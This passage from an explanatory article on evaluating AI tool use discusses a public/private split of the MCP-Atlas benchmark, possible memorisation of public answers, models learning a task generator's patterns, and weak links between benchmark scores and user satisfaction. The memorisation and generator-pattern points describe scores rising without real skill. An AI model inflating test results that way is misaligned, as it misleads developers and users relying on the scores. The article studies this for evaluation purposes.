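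Writing new tasks by hand takes too long to do regularly, so Bandi and colleagues published half of MCP-Atlas and kept the other half private. Nineteen of the 20 models scored higher on the public half, by up to 9.6 percentage points. The models may have memorised answers, or the public half may be easier, which would raise every model's score. The second explanation fits less well with the average gap being 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's, but the comparison covers only a few models from each company. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate.

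Fresh tasks prevent a model from remembering particular answers, but it can still learn the generator's patterns. A model trained on programs from the generator used for the test could learn its typical phrasing, its most common branches and the usual contents of `RESULT`. It would then do better on new tasks from that generator without necessarily getting better at using tools elsewhere. Testing the model on tasks from a different generator for the same API would help detect this.

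### From test scores to real use

Even a valid generated suite doesn't estimate how often a model will fail in practice, because its requests differ from those people make. StateGen favours rare combinations of calls, whereas users repeat a few common ones. Suppose a model succeeds with 90% of ordinary requests and 40% of unusual ones. If half the tasks in a suite are unusual, the model will score 65%. If only 5% of users' requests are unusual, it will succeed 87.5% of the time. A developer with records of real requests could weight the test results to match, but a new API has no such records.

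MCP-Atlas doesn't show whether results carry over to real use either. Its servers are real, but experts invented the requests and deliberately made them difficult. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between models' scores on a generated tool-use suite and their success with real users of the same tools.

The nearest evidence comes from programming assistants. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares changes in benchmark scores with changes in users' ratings across several kinds of task. The correlation between them was 0.66 when the model changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, and −0.11 when it changed from Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5. The analysis was exploratory and covered only a few kinds of task. But it used established benchmarks made up of realistic programming problems chosen by people, so scores on randomly assembled call sequences are unlikely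 to predict users' satisfaction any better.
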